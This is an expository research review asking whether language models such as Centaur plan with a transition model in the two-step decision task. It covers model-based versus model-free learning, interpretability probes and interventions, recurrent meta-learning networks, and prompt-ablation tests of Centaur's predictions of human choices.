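# Do language models plan with a transition model? Evidence from choices made in a single forward pass

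## The two-step task and what counts as a transition model

Centaur is a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million human choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). In one experiment, the two-step task, some of its simulated runs look like those of a planner. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues object that such choices come from "a single forward pass" with "no explicit representation of T(s,a,s')" (*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, 2026). They argue that Centaur therefore reproduces the effect of model-based reasoning without its mechanism.

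A transition model is information about which states follow each action and how often. T(s,a,s') is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s'. A choice is model-based if it combines a transition model with the values of the states that actions lead to, and model-free if it relies on stored action values, learned from past reward, without using a transition model. A forward pass is one run of a network from input to a next-token prediction, with no written reasoning in between.

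The distinction between model-based and model-free choice is much older than language models. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the test that was long the gold standard for telling them apart. An animal learns to press two levers that deliver pellets of different flavours. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, away from the levers, and watch which lever the animal presses when no pellets are delivered. A model-based animal favours the lever for the other flavour, because its choice depends on a representation of the outcome. A model-free animal presses both as before, because the stored value of each lever dates from before the illness. This test can be used only once on each animal. The two-step task repeats something like it hundreds of times by letting the value of the outcomes drift while a person plays.

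### The task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, ran the original version with 17 people in a brain scanner. On each trial, the person first picked one of two options labelled with Tibetan characters. That choice led to one of two second-stage states, which differed in colour, where the person picked between two more options and either won money or did not. Each first-stage option led to its own usual state 70% of the time (a common transition) and to the other state 30% of the time (a rare one). These odds stayed fixed, but the chance of winning from each of the four second-stage options drifted independently between 25% and 75%, by a small random step on each trial. A session lasted 201 trials.

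What the participants knew beforehand matters for the comparison with language models. Daw and colleagues told them that the chances of winning would change, that the transition odds would not, and that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the two states. The participants had to learn from playing which option led mainly to which state.

A model-free learner values an option by a running correction:

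Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

Here Q(s,a) is the current estimate of the value of action a in state s, δ is the reward prediction error (the outcome minus what the estimate predicted), and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far each update moves the estimate. The formula has no term for where the action usually leads. Since the first choice never produces a reward directly, its value has to depend on what happens later in the trial. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) gives the full version, which updates the value of the first choice using both the value of the option chosen at the second stage and the final reward.

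A model-based learner works out the value of a first-stage option from its possible consequences:

Q(a) = Σ T(a,s') V(s'), summed over the states s' that can follow

V(s') is the value of state s', which Kool and colleagues take to be the value of the better of the two options there. The two learners differ only at the first stage. At the second stage there is nothing to look ahead to, so both correct their estimates of the four winning chances in the same way after each outcome.

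Suppose option A usually leads to the red state and option B to the blue one, and that red is currently worth 0.8 and blue 0.3. Then

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45

and a model-based learner prefers A. The gap of 0.20 is simply 0.4 times the difference between the two states, because the shared terms cancel and leave (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.3). It follows that the exact odds hardly matter to which option comes out ahead. A learner that mistakenly took the odds to be 60/40, or 90/10, would still prefer A. It would only prefer it less or more strongly, and the models that researchers fit to choices already have a separate parameter for how strongly a difference in value sways the choice. So purely model-based choices in this task need a representation of which option usually leads where. They are weak evidence of anything finer than that.

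### Staying or switching after a rare transition

The task distinguishes the two strategies by what a learner chooses after a rare transition. Suppose a learner has no preferences yet, so all its values are 0.5, and its learning rate is also 0.5 (Daw and colleagues estimated a median of 0.54 for the first stage). It picks A, a rare transition takes it to blue, and it wins there.

A model-free learner credits the reward directly to the first choice, so its value for A rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, and it picks A again. A model-based learner instead raises the value of blue to 0.75. Because B usually leads to blue, B is now worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, while A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575. This learner therefore tends to switch to B, even though choosing A was just rewarded.

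| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | tends to stay | tends to stay |
| Common transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, reward | tends to stay | tends to switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | tends to switch | tends to stay |

Model-free choice shows an effect of reward alone, and model-based choice shows an interaction between reward and transition. The participants in the study by Daw and colleagues showed both. Reward made them more likely to stay overall, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. The data also favoured a hybrid of the two strategies over either alone, with a median weight of 39% on model-based value and 61% on model-free value. With those weights, A in the example still leads B by about 0.11 after the rewarded rare transition,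 compared with about 0.19 if the same reward had followed a common transition. A mixed strategy therefore tends to repeat rewarded choices, but less so when the reward followed a rare transition.

Win rates don't distinguish the two strategies. When Akam and colleagues simulated the original task with each learner tuned to do as well as it could, the model-free learner won on 55.8% of trials and the model-based learner on 55.7%. The evidence therefore has to come from the pattern of staying and switching, but they also warn that some model-free strategies can produce the model-based pattern.

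### What one forward pass can do

Llama, like most current language models, is a transformer. It first turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 80 of them in Llama 3.1 70B. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network transforms the result. The layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which the next layer takes as input. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. For Centaur, that token might be the letter of a spaceship.

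The weights, the numbers that fix what each layer does, are frozen, so no reward in the transcript changes them. Da Pelo and colleagues make this one of their points against Centaur. But the prompt contains the whole history of the session, and attention can draw on all of it. If Centaur has anything like a running estimate of how good the red planet is, that estimate is in the activations, the temporary numbers that the network computes from the prompt on each run.

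"Single" is also slightly misleading, because one forward pass contains many successive steps, and each layer can use the results of earlier layers. The choice on trial 150 can also draw on intermediate results from earlier positions in the text, such as those computed when the network processed the outcome of trial 149. The number of layers limits how many steps a pass can run in series, and a problem that needs a long search could exceed that limit.

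In the two-step task, an option's model-based value is a weighted sum of two numbers. To compute it, a network has to estimate how good each state is, find which option usually leads to which state, and combine the two. This is not trivial, but it doesn't require searching a tree of moves, and there is no reason in advance to think a single forward pass couldn't do it.

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) supports this with a proof that transformers can approximate a version of UCB-VI, an algorithm for small worlds with a finite list of states and actions. UCB-VI is model-based by any definition, because it estimates transition probabilities from experience and works backwards from them to the value of each action, with a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but it leaves open whether training on text and human choices ever produces them.

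The network also doesn't always have to discover the transitions for itself, because some prompts describe them. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024 preprint) reproduces its prompts. In one spaceship version, the instructions explain that each rocket flies to one planet most of the time. They also advise the player to pick the rocket most likely to reach the preferred alien's planet, which is the model-based strategy. The network still has to infer from the trial record which rocket goes where. The magic-carpet version, which tests whether Centaur copes with a new cover story, states that carpet K "generally flies to Pink Mountain" and carpet O to Blue Mountain. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology tests for language models, goes further and names each spaceship after its usual destination, so the history contains entries in which the traveller boards the ship to planet Y and arrives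 at planet X.

None of these prompts gives the figures 70 and 30. By the arithmetic above it would make little difference if they did.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) includes a related two-step task in an "instruction-ablated" form, which drops the introductory explanation and keeps only the record of ships, planets and treasure. A model given this prompt can get the transitions only from the record or from its training.

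The wording of the instructions also affects people. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women*, a clinical study that adopted the magic-carpet story, cites earlier work in which people relied mostly on model-based strategies when the story explained every transition. By that account, some choices that looked model-free in older experiments came from people who had misunderstood the task. Comparing Centaur with humans therefore also means comparing the instructions each received.

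### Four things "having a transition model" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the fact that researchers use the phrase for quite different things.

The plainest case is a separate component trained to predict what each action will do, whose predictions another part of the system uses. Engineers often build model-based systems this way. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, remark that in such systems there is "no mystery involved", because the designers decided where the model sits. Recent examples are IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate the video games Breakout and Pong. The simulated planner of Kool and colleagues is a simpler example, since it is given the transition odds as a table. Centaur's architecture has no such component, so if this is all that Da Pelo and colleagues mean by "explicit",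 they are right.

A transition model can also be information in a network's activations that the network uses to produce its output, even though nobody put it there. Li and colleagues define this for models of the current state of the world. They test whether a simple function can recover the state from the activations at some layer, and whether the rest of the network depends on the information recovered. They deliberately leave the effects of actions to future work, so their definition needs extending to fit the two-step task. The natural extension would require activations that encode "K usually leads to Pink Mountain", such that changing them changes the choice of carpet. How a network was trained does not determine whether it has such a model. Li and colleagues point to navigation agents that developed something like internal maps even though their training was model-free. This seems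 the most important of the four meanings for the dispute over Centaur, because a network can have a transition model in this sense without having a separate component for it.

Information can also be stored in the weights. A language model can often complete a sentence about where a railway line ends when the prompt contains no hint of the answer, so training must have stored the fact in the weights. In the two-step task, the weights can hold only part of the necessary information. Fine-tuning could store the general pattern that each ship has one usual destination and occasionally goes elsewhere, but the particular pairing has to come from the prompt. The example transcripts use different letters for the ships and carpets, so a fixed memory that "S goes to the blue planet" would be useless in the next session. Stored information affects a choice only if the forward pass brings it into the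 activations.

The weakest meaning is that someone could work out the transition probabilities by watching the behaviour. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is possible for any agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals. Their method offers the agent either-or goals, in which it must commit to one of two incompatible aims, and notes which it goes for. A competent agent goes for the likelier one, so each choice gives away a little about the odds. For a transition with true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most

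√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ (not the prediction error from before) is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. For a 70% transition and an agent that never falls short, sequences of 43 sub-goals bring the error down to 0.1. Richens and colleagues also show where this stops. From an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even one that does this perfectly, nobody can recover anything useful about the transitions.

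The proof is about information, so the recovered model need not correspond to any identifiable part of the agent. Li and colleagues would not accept being able to recover a model as sufficient for a world model in their sense. Their counterexample is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a giant lookup table of move sequences. They find it unhelpful to call the table a model of the game. The theorem also does not transfer easily to Centaur, because it applies to an agent that pursues many different goals in the same environment, and a two-step transcript has only one goal, collecting treasure.

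### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

To find out whether a network has a transition model in its activations, researchers mostly use three tools.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict something from a network's activations, such as which carpet usually goes to Pink Mountain. If it succeeds on examples it has not seen before, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and Li and colleagues warn that even a linear probe is fairly powerful in so large a space. The probe may pick up a fact about the world from one part of the activations while the network's output depends entirely on another part.

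Li and colleagues call a world model "learned" only if the same kind of simple function used as the probe could not extract it directly from the input. When the prompt already says that K generally flies to Pink Mountain, a probe that recovers the pairing may have found little more than a copy of the prompt. Recovering the pairing would be stronger evidence if the model had to infer it from the record of trials.

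Interventions test whether a network uses the information it represents. The researcher changes some activations, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked how positive a review was. When researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. In the two-step task, a researcher would swap the network's internal pairing of carpets and mountains, leave its record of coins unchanged, and see whether a reward now makes the network more likely to choose the other carpet next.

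The method works well when researchers know what to look for. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) applied probes and interventions to IRIS and DIAMOND. The probes showed that the game state was approximately linear in the activations, and the interventions confirmed that the systems use it, with correlations above 0.95. Both systems were trained specifically to predict what comes next on the screen.

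In a language model, a failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one. Several layers may write the same information into the residual stream, so a change at one layer can leave copies intact at others. An intervention can also succeed only partly, since a network might well use a transition model on some trials, or for some part of a choice, and shortcuts for the rest. Networks that play the board game Othello, for example, have an internal representation of the board that interventions can change, but Li and colleagues note that these networks also rely on brittle rules of thumb. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) cites related work that describes an Othello model's computations as "bags of heuristics".

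Probes and interventions both require the researcher to guess in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder reduces that need. It is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and these features are often easier to interpret than single neurons. Researchers label each feature by looking at when it is active. A feature that is active whenever a trial ends in a rare transition would be interesting, but its label would be a human interpretation of a correlation, much as with a probe, and a different autoencoder may divide the same activations differently. Only an intervention, such as removing the feature and rerunning the trial, can show whether it contributes to the choice.

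## Simulated learners and a recurrent network that look model-based

Recording and altering activations takes a lot of work, so claims about planning usually start from behaviour. In the two-step task, the relevant behaviour is the pattern of staying and switching after rare transitions. Akam and colleagues simulated several learners that never look ahead and found that some still produce the same pattern as a planner. This happens partly because the standard analysis can give misleading results when the task is changed in certain ways, and partly because some habitual strategies are more sophisticated than plain model-free learning.

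### How a change to the task misleads the analysis

Planning brings almost no extra reward in the original task, and animals soon abandon a strategy that doesn't help them. Researchers who work with animals have therefore tried to make good choices increase reward by more. Akam and colleagues simulated a version in which each first-stage option leads to its usual state 80% of the time and each second-stage state offers only one option. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. In this version, the best model-based learner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the best model-free learner on 59.4%.

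The model-free learner credits each outcome directly to the first choice, so the transition cannot affect its update. But Akam and colleagues found a strong interaction between reward and transition (p < 10⁻¹⁰) when they ran the usual regression, which uses reward, transition and their interaction to predict whether the learner repeats its first choice. This interaction is supposed to indicate planning.

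The cause lies in the values the learner already held when the trial began. Suppose red is currently the good state, so that option A, which usually leads to red, is the correct choice. The chance of each kind of trial then depends on whether the learner chose correctly:

| What happens on the trial | After the correct choice | After the wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 64% | 16% |
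| Common transition, no reward | 16% | 64% |
| Rare transition, reward | 4% | 16% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 16% | 4% |

Rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare transitions are each four times as likely after a correct choice as after a wrong one. For unrewarded common transitions and rewarded rare transitions, the ratio is reversed. A model-free learner mostly chooses correctly when its values already favour the correct option by a wide margin, and it tends to make mistakes when the values are close. Sorting trials by transition and reward therefore also sorts them by how strongly the learner preferred its choice beforehand. The learner keeps repeating choices it strongly preferred, and this repetition appears in the regression as an effect of the transition.

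In the original task the effect is tiny. If one state pays 60% of the time and the other 40%, with 70/30 transitions, the ratio drops from four to 1.5. Akam and colleagues could detect the interaction in 100,000 simulated trials, but they did not think it gave reason to doubt the existing human studies. Kool and colleagues found a similar problem in another variant, in which two different pairs of options lead to the same two states. Only a planner should apply what it learned with one pair to the other, but their model-free learner seemed to do so slightly, because it had already learned to prefer the option leading to the better state in each pair.

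A fairly simple correction is to add a regression term for the tendency to repeat correct choices. With this term, the interaction was no longer significant for the model-free learner (p = 0.67), while for the planner it shrank by about a third but remained. When the rewards drifted instead of swapping, the term also had to reflect how much better the correct option was.

### Habits that pass for planning

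The correction doesn't help with a learner that has learned a better habit, such as the one Akam and colleagues call "reward-as-cue". This learner treats the first choice as four different situations, depending on which state the last trial ended in and whether it was rewarded, and learns ordinary model-free values for A and B in each. After enough practice, it follows a fixed rule of choosing A after a reward in red or no reward in blue, and B otherwise.

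Suppose the learner picks A, a rare transition takes it to blue, and it wins. The rule now recommends B, so the learner switches, just as a planner would. It has learned only that B tends to be rewarded after a reward in blue, not that B usually leads to blue. This pattern holds whichever state is currently the good one, so the learner can keep the same values through every swap. On the altered task, the rule got more reward than either standard model-free learner.

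Testing the influence of earlier trials distinguishes this habit from planning, because the habit uses only the last trial. A planner's choices reflect several past trials, with gradually less weight on older ones.

A second strategy passes that test as well. The "latent-state" learner assumes that either red or blue is the good state at any moment, and keeps a running probability p that it is red. After each outcome it applies Bayes' rule:

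p ← p L(red) / [p L(red) + (1 − p) L(blue)]

L(red) is the probability of the outcome just seen if red is the good state, and L(blue) is its probability if blue is. The learner then allows for a small chance h that the states have swapped:

p ← (1 − h)p + h(1 − p)

If p starts at 0.5 and h is 0.02, which matches a swap every 50 trials on average, a reward in red raises p to 0.8 and the allowance for swaps lowers it to 0.788. A second reward in red raises it to about 0.92. A failure in blue has the same effect as a reward in red. The learner mostly chooses A when p is above 0.5 and B when it is below.

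These formulas include neither the first action nor the transition probabilities. The latent-state learner still stayed and switched like the planner, the influence of past trials on its choices faded in the same gradual way, and it earned about as much reward. It also closely resembled the planner in the original task.

Akam and colleagues could still tell the two apart by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits. Each model fitted its own simulated data better than the other model did, but the margins were small, particularly in the original task. They also had ten sessions of 10,000 trials, whereas a person usually plays about 200 trials.

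They still doubt that such habits explain most human results, because the participants knew how the transitions worked and the link between the place of a reward and the best next choice shows up only over many swaps. They think people with a lot of extra practice may be an exception, since their apparently model-based choices no longer suffered when they did a second demanding task at the same time. Neural networks are more like these practiced participants than like newcomers, because training can put them through thousands of sessions.

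### Reversing the transitions during the task

Akam and colleagues suggested reversing the transitions from time to time, so that the option that had led mainly to red now leads mainly to blue. A reward in red then no longer indicates which option to choose next, so a fixed rule fails. A planner can cope by updating its estimate of where each option leads.

In *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection*, Akam, Rodrigues-Vaz and colleagues (2021) tested 17 mice over about 230,000 trials. A mouse poked its nose into a top or bottom port, which lit up a port on the left or right where it might get water. Both the reward odds and the transitions changed between blocks that averaged about 64 trials. Mice behaved so differently in a version with fixed transitions that the researchers suspected they were using a different strategy.

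The mice adjusted somewhat faster after a reversal of the transitions (a time constant of 17.6 trials) than after a reversal of the rewards (22.7 trials). There is no obvious reason for a simple model-free learner to show this difference, since in both cases it learns only that one port now yields less reward. The model that best fitted the mice's choices combined model-based and model-free control with forgetting and a tendency to repeat old choices.

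Reversals also change the pattern of choices that planning produces. A planner picks the option it expects to lead to the better state. A common transition confirms its estimate of where that option leads, so it becomes more likely to repeat the choice whether or not it was rewarded. In simulations of the mouse task, the model-based learner showed large separate effects of reward and transition, and only a small interaction. The mice showed both separate effects but no significant interaction between the previous trial's reward and transition (p = 0.79). Applying the classic test to this task would have led to the wrong conclusion that the mice did not plan.

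The researchers also recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, and disrupted its activity with light. Its neurons carried predictions of which state an action would lead to. The mice needed the region to update model-based strategies, but not to simply reinforce rewarded actions. The recordings and the disruption provide the same kinds of evidence as probes and interventions do in artificial networks.

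Reversals do not rule out every fixed rule. A learner could track four hidden situations instead of two, one for each combination of which state is good and which way the transitions currently run. It would choose A if red is good and A leads to red, or if blue is good and A leads to blue. This rule is much harder to learn, but a flexible network with enough practice might manage it. Its activations would then have to encode where each action leads, even if it never simulated a step ahead.

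### Revaluation tests

In another kind of test, the experimenter changes something later in the sequence and checks whether the learner's first choice adjusts before the learner has tried it again. The experiment with levers and flavoured pellets changed only the value of the outcome, but an experimenter can also change a transition.

The difference matters most for a strategy that lies between the model-free and the model-based, the successor representation. A learner that uses it stores a table M(a,s) of how often it expects to visit each state s after taking action a, and multiplies the entries by the rewards R(s) found there:

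Q(a) = Σ M(a,s) R(s), summed over all later states s

In a simple example, a left door leads to room 1 and then to a box with ten coins, and a right door leads to room 2 and then to a box with one coin. The learner knows the whole layout and goes left. In a reward revaluation, the experimenter takes the learner straight to the first box, which is now empty. A model-free learner still goes left, because its stored value for the left door has not changed. A learner with a successor table still predicts that the left door leads to the first box, but it now values that box at zero, so it goes right. A model-based learner also goes right.

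In a transition revaluation, the coins stay in place, but the experimenter starts the learner in each room, where it finds that room 1 now leads to the poor box and room 2 to the rich one. A model-based learner combines this with what it learned about the doors and goes right. The successor learner still goes left because its table entry for the left door is a total over the whole path, and a basic version corrects that entry only after going through the door again.

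| Strategy | Reward revaluation | Transition revaluation | First transitions reverse during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values | does not adjust | does not adjust | relearns from reward alone |
| Fixed rule based on where rewards occur | adjusts if training included such changes | does not adjust | fails |
| Successor representation | adjusts | does not adjust | relearns its table |
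| Model-based | adjusts | adjusts | relearns its transition model |

The two-step task cannot separate the last two rows. Only one transition lies between the first choice and the rewarded state, so a table of expected visits is the same as a table of transition probabilities. A task needs at least one more step to separate them. Akam and colleagues mention the successor representation as another way to approximate planning with less computation, and they prefer to think of model-free and model-based control as a spectrum. They still think the interesting question is whether a learner predicts the next state from the action it is considering.

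### How little planning earns

A system trained to win rewards will develop planning only if planning helps it win. Akam and colleagues reported that in the original task, neither the model-based nor the model-free learner did significantly better than one that made its first choice at random and learned only at the second stage. Kool and colleagues varied the learning rate, the randomness of choice and the weight on model-based values, and found that the weight made almost no difference to winnings, whatever the other settings.

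They identified five causes of the weak link between planning and reward. The chances of winning stay within a narrow range, so the options rarely differ much. Those chances also drift slowly enough for a model-free learner to keep up. Rare transitions spoil some good first choices, and having a second choice in each state lets either learner recover from a bad one. A single win or loss is also weak evidence of an option's true value. Fixing only one of these hardly helped, but fixing all five made the link about 230 times as strong in simulations.

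Kool and colleagues then gave the original task to 207 people and the redesigned one to 199. The correlation between a person's estimated weight on model-based values and the reward they earned was 0.10 (not significant) in the original task and 0.55 in the redesigned one. People also seemed to plan more when planning earned more reward, with a median weight of 0.48 in the redesigned task and 0.27 in the original. However, Kool and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the new task, such as its fixed transitions or its negative rewards, might have caused the increase.

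### A recurrent network trained without a model

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a version of the task in which planning does increase reward. They trained a recurrent network, which processes its input one step at a time and carries some of its activations forward as a memory. At each step, the network received the current state, its previous action and the previous reward. A model-free algorithm adjusted its weights to increase the total reward.

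One action led to state S2 75% of the time and to S3 otherwise, and the other action did the opposite. These odds never changed. In each episode of ten trials, one state, picked at random, gave a reward 90% of the time, and the other gave one 10% of the time. A player that always chose the action more likely to reach the better state would be rewarded on 70% of trials, compared with 30% for always choosing the other action.

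After training, Wang and colleagues froze the network's weights and ran it on new episodes. It still learned which state was being rewarded, so this learning had to take place in its activations. When they withheld the reward input, performance fell to chance. Centaur's frozen weights therefore don't in themselves stop it from adapting within a session.

The network's choices showed the full model-based pattern, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce the same pattern, as Akam's simulations had shown, and added, "Indeed, we suspect this may be how our network in fact operates."

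Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) extended this work in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, which proposes that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex in much the same way. The transition probabilities were now 80/20 and still fixed, and the good and bad states had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. They trained eight copies of the network for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each and tested them with frozen weights. The networks' choices again looked model-based, and events up to five trials back affected them.

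The 2018 paper describes this longer influence, which rats also show, as ruling out an alternative model-free mechanism. The influence counts against reward-as-cue, which depends only on the last trial, but not against the latent-state strategy, whose choices also reflect a longer history.

They also compared the network's reward prediction errors with those of two reference algorithms, one model-based and one model-free. The model-based errors accounted for 89% of the variance, and the part distinctive to the model-free errors accounted for essentially none. This is not strong evidence for planning, because the model-based algorithm both calculated ahead and kept a running probability of which state was the good one, exactly as the latent-state learner does. A network that tracked only this probability, and had learned what each state was worth given it, should produce much the same errors.

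### A planning procedure or a summary of the hidden state

The network may have learned a procedure that looks up where each action leads and combines this with the value of the states. Or it may only track which state is currently good and have a fixed response for each possibility.

Alver and Precup (2021), in *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, argue that networks like this one carry a belief about which task they are in. In one experiment, one of two arms always gave a reward and the network had ten pulls. They compared an ordinary network with one whose memory they wiped after every pull, but which received the identity of the good arm as input from the second pull on. Both networks guessed on the first pull and chose correctly afterwards, averaging 9.5 rewards. They also matched each other in a corridor with a goal at one end. These results show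 that being given the task's identity is enough to produce the behaviour. They are less direct evidence that the ordinary network stores that information, because Alver and Precup did not read it out of the activations.

Alver and Precup did not test the two-step task, but they think their account explains Wang's result. Updating a belief correctly generally requires a model of the transitions, so in their view model-based behaviour is what one should expect. In this particular task, though, the argument doesn't seem to work. Write b(i) for the belief that state i is the good one. After action a leads to state s' and reward r, the new belief is proportional to

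T(a,s') × P(r | s', i) × b(i)

The transition probabilities are the same whichever state is good, so T(a,s') multiplies every possibility equally and cancels when the beliefs are scaled to add up to one. Updating the beliefs therefore requires only the reward and the state reached, which is part of the network's input. In the 2016 version, every outcome multiplies or divides the odds that S2 is the good state by nine, so a running tally would be enough. If the transitions also reversed, T would differ between the possible situations and would no longer cancel.

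In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, Li and Mattar (2022) examined the question more directly by training recurrent networks on the task. The networks' activations grouped by the state the trial had reached and whether it was rewarded. Within each group they lay along a curve, and their position on it roughly matched the probability of each action. Of the several kinds of learner Li and Mattar fitted to the networks' choices, the model-based and latent-state families did best, but only the latent-state model matched the choice probabilities trial by trial. The networks moved closer to that model with more training. The paper is a conference abstract and reports no intervention on the activations, but its results agree with what Wang and colleagues suspected in 2016.

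Such a network still depends on the transitions in one sense. It learned to choose a particular action when S2 is good because that action usually led to S2 during training and so earned more. The weights store this knowledge as a ready-made response, so the network need not retrieve the transitions separately when it chooses. This was possible because the transitions stayed the same in every episode. Wang and colleagues expected more varied training to push networks further towards explicit planning, and cited recurrent networks that approximate dynamic programming, a standard planning method, after training on random mazes. Centaur's transcripts are more varied in at least one respect, since the spaceships' letters change between sessions, so a ready-made response of this kind would not be enough.

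## Centaur's predictions of human two-step choices

Wang and colleagues' recurrent networks learned the two-step task from rewards, whereas Binz and colleagues trained Centaur only to predict which option a person would choose next. Any planning Centaur does must therefore come from Llama's earlier training on text, or have been learned because planning helps predict the choices of people who plan.

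### Training on human choices

The training data, called Psych-101, contains 160 psychology experiments that the researchers transcribed into English by hand. It covers 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, with the instructions first and then every trial in order. Three of the experiments use the two-step task: two by Kool and colleagues (2016, 2017) and one by Zorowitz and Niv (2023).

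Llama's own weights stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The researchers used low-rank adaptation, a method that adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. If X is the input to a layer and W its weights, the output changes from XW to

XW + αXL₁L₂

Here L₁ has eight columns, L₂ has eight rows, and α scales the correction. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 64 million. Over the whole network, the added numbers came to 0.15% of Llama's parameters, and training took about five days on one graphics processor.

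Only the human choices counted towards the training error, so fine-tuning did not directly train Centaur to predict where a spaceship would land or whether an alien would give treasure. Centaur differs in this from the game simulators IRIS and DIAMOND, which are trained to predict what happens next in a game.

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a step towards a unified theory of cognition and leave the theory to later research. They do not claim to have found a transition model inside Centaur.

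### Fit to people outside the training data

The researchers kept 10% of the participants out of training and tested Centaur on their choices. The score was the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked, averaged over all choices. Lower is better, and assigning each of two options a probability of 0.5 scores about 0.693.

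Across all experiments, Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56. For the two-step task, the specialised model was Daw and colleagues' hybrid of model-based and model-free learning. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on 9,702 choices from the magic-carpet version of the task, whose story does not appear in Psych-101.

| Average NLL | Two-step experiments in Psych-101 | Magic-carpet version |
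|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Hybrid cognitive model | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama without fine-tuning | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A model would score 0.50 if it gave every actual choice a probability of about 61%, and 0.60 if it gave each one about 55%. The advantage is moderate, and it is almost as large with the new story, so Centaur has evidently learned more than phrases about spaceships.

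It is much less clear whether Centaur's advantage has anything to do with planning. The hybrid model used a single set of parameters for everyone, although people differ a lot in how model-based they are and how often they simply repeat a choice. Centaur's prompt includes each person's earlier choices, so it can adjust its predictions to that person as the session goes on. In the magic-carpet test, the hybrid model's parameters were fitted to people who had played the spaceship version. When Da Pelo and colleagues instead evaluated a hybrid model fitted to other players of the carpet version, the NLL fell from 0.61 to 0.588, which closes about a fifth of the gap with Centaur.

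The averages also cover both choices in each trial, so Centaur's entire advantage could come from the second stage, where no planning is needed. First-stage choices after rare transitions would be far more informative about planning, but they make up only a small part of the average.

Much smaller models do nearly as well. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet fine-tuned fourteen models on Psych-101. One with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of Centaur's size, scored 0.51, 0.54 and 0.52 on the three two-step experiments, while Centaur scored 0.48, 0.53 and 0.51 in their own run. Before fine-tuning, the small model scored close to chance on two of the three experiments (0.69 and 0.67).

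Oh and Gobet think models of this kind may be near the noise ceiling, the point beyond which human choices are too random to predict. If so, a model doesn't have to be very large to reach that ceiling in the two-step task. It doesn't seem to need better planning in general either, since fine-tuning on human choices made six of eight models significantly worse at a set of formal planning questions.

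Centaur also does not predict choices well in every version of the task. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduces Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that is 3.5 times as large, and Oh and Gobet tested the models on two of its two-step experiments. In one, Centaur scored 0.46, about as well as the best of the smaller models. In the other, where each trial showed four arrows, Centaur again scored 0.46, but several small models did better, scoring about 0.25, including some with no fine-tuning.

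### Removing or masking parts of the prompt

If Centaur's predictions depend on a transition model, they should get worse when the information needed to build one is removed from the prompt. Researchers have changed Centaur's prompts to try to find out what it relies on.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks with altered prompts. In one condition, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of the trials. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. In a third, they deleted everything except the person's choices. They expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance in the first and third conditions, and to answer J in the second.

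Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading. When given only the choices, it did so on two. Liu and Ding concluded that it "relies on superficial statistical cues" and doesn't truly understand instructions. They also found that every change to the prompt made its predictions significantly worse, so it was using the rest of the text too.

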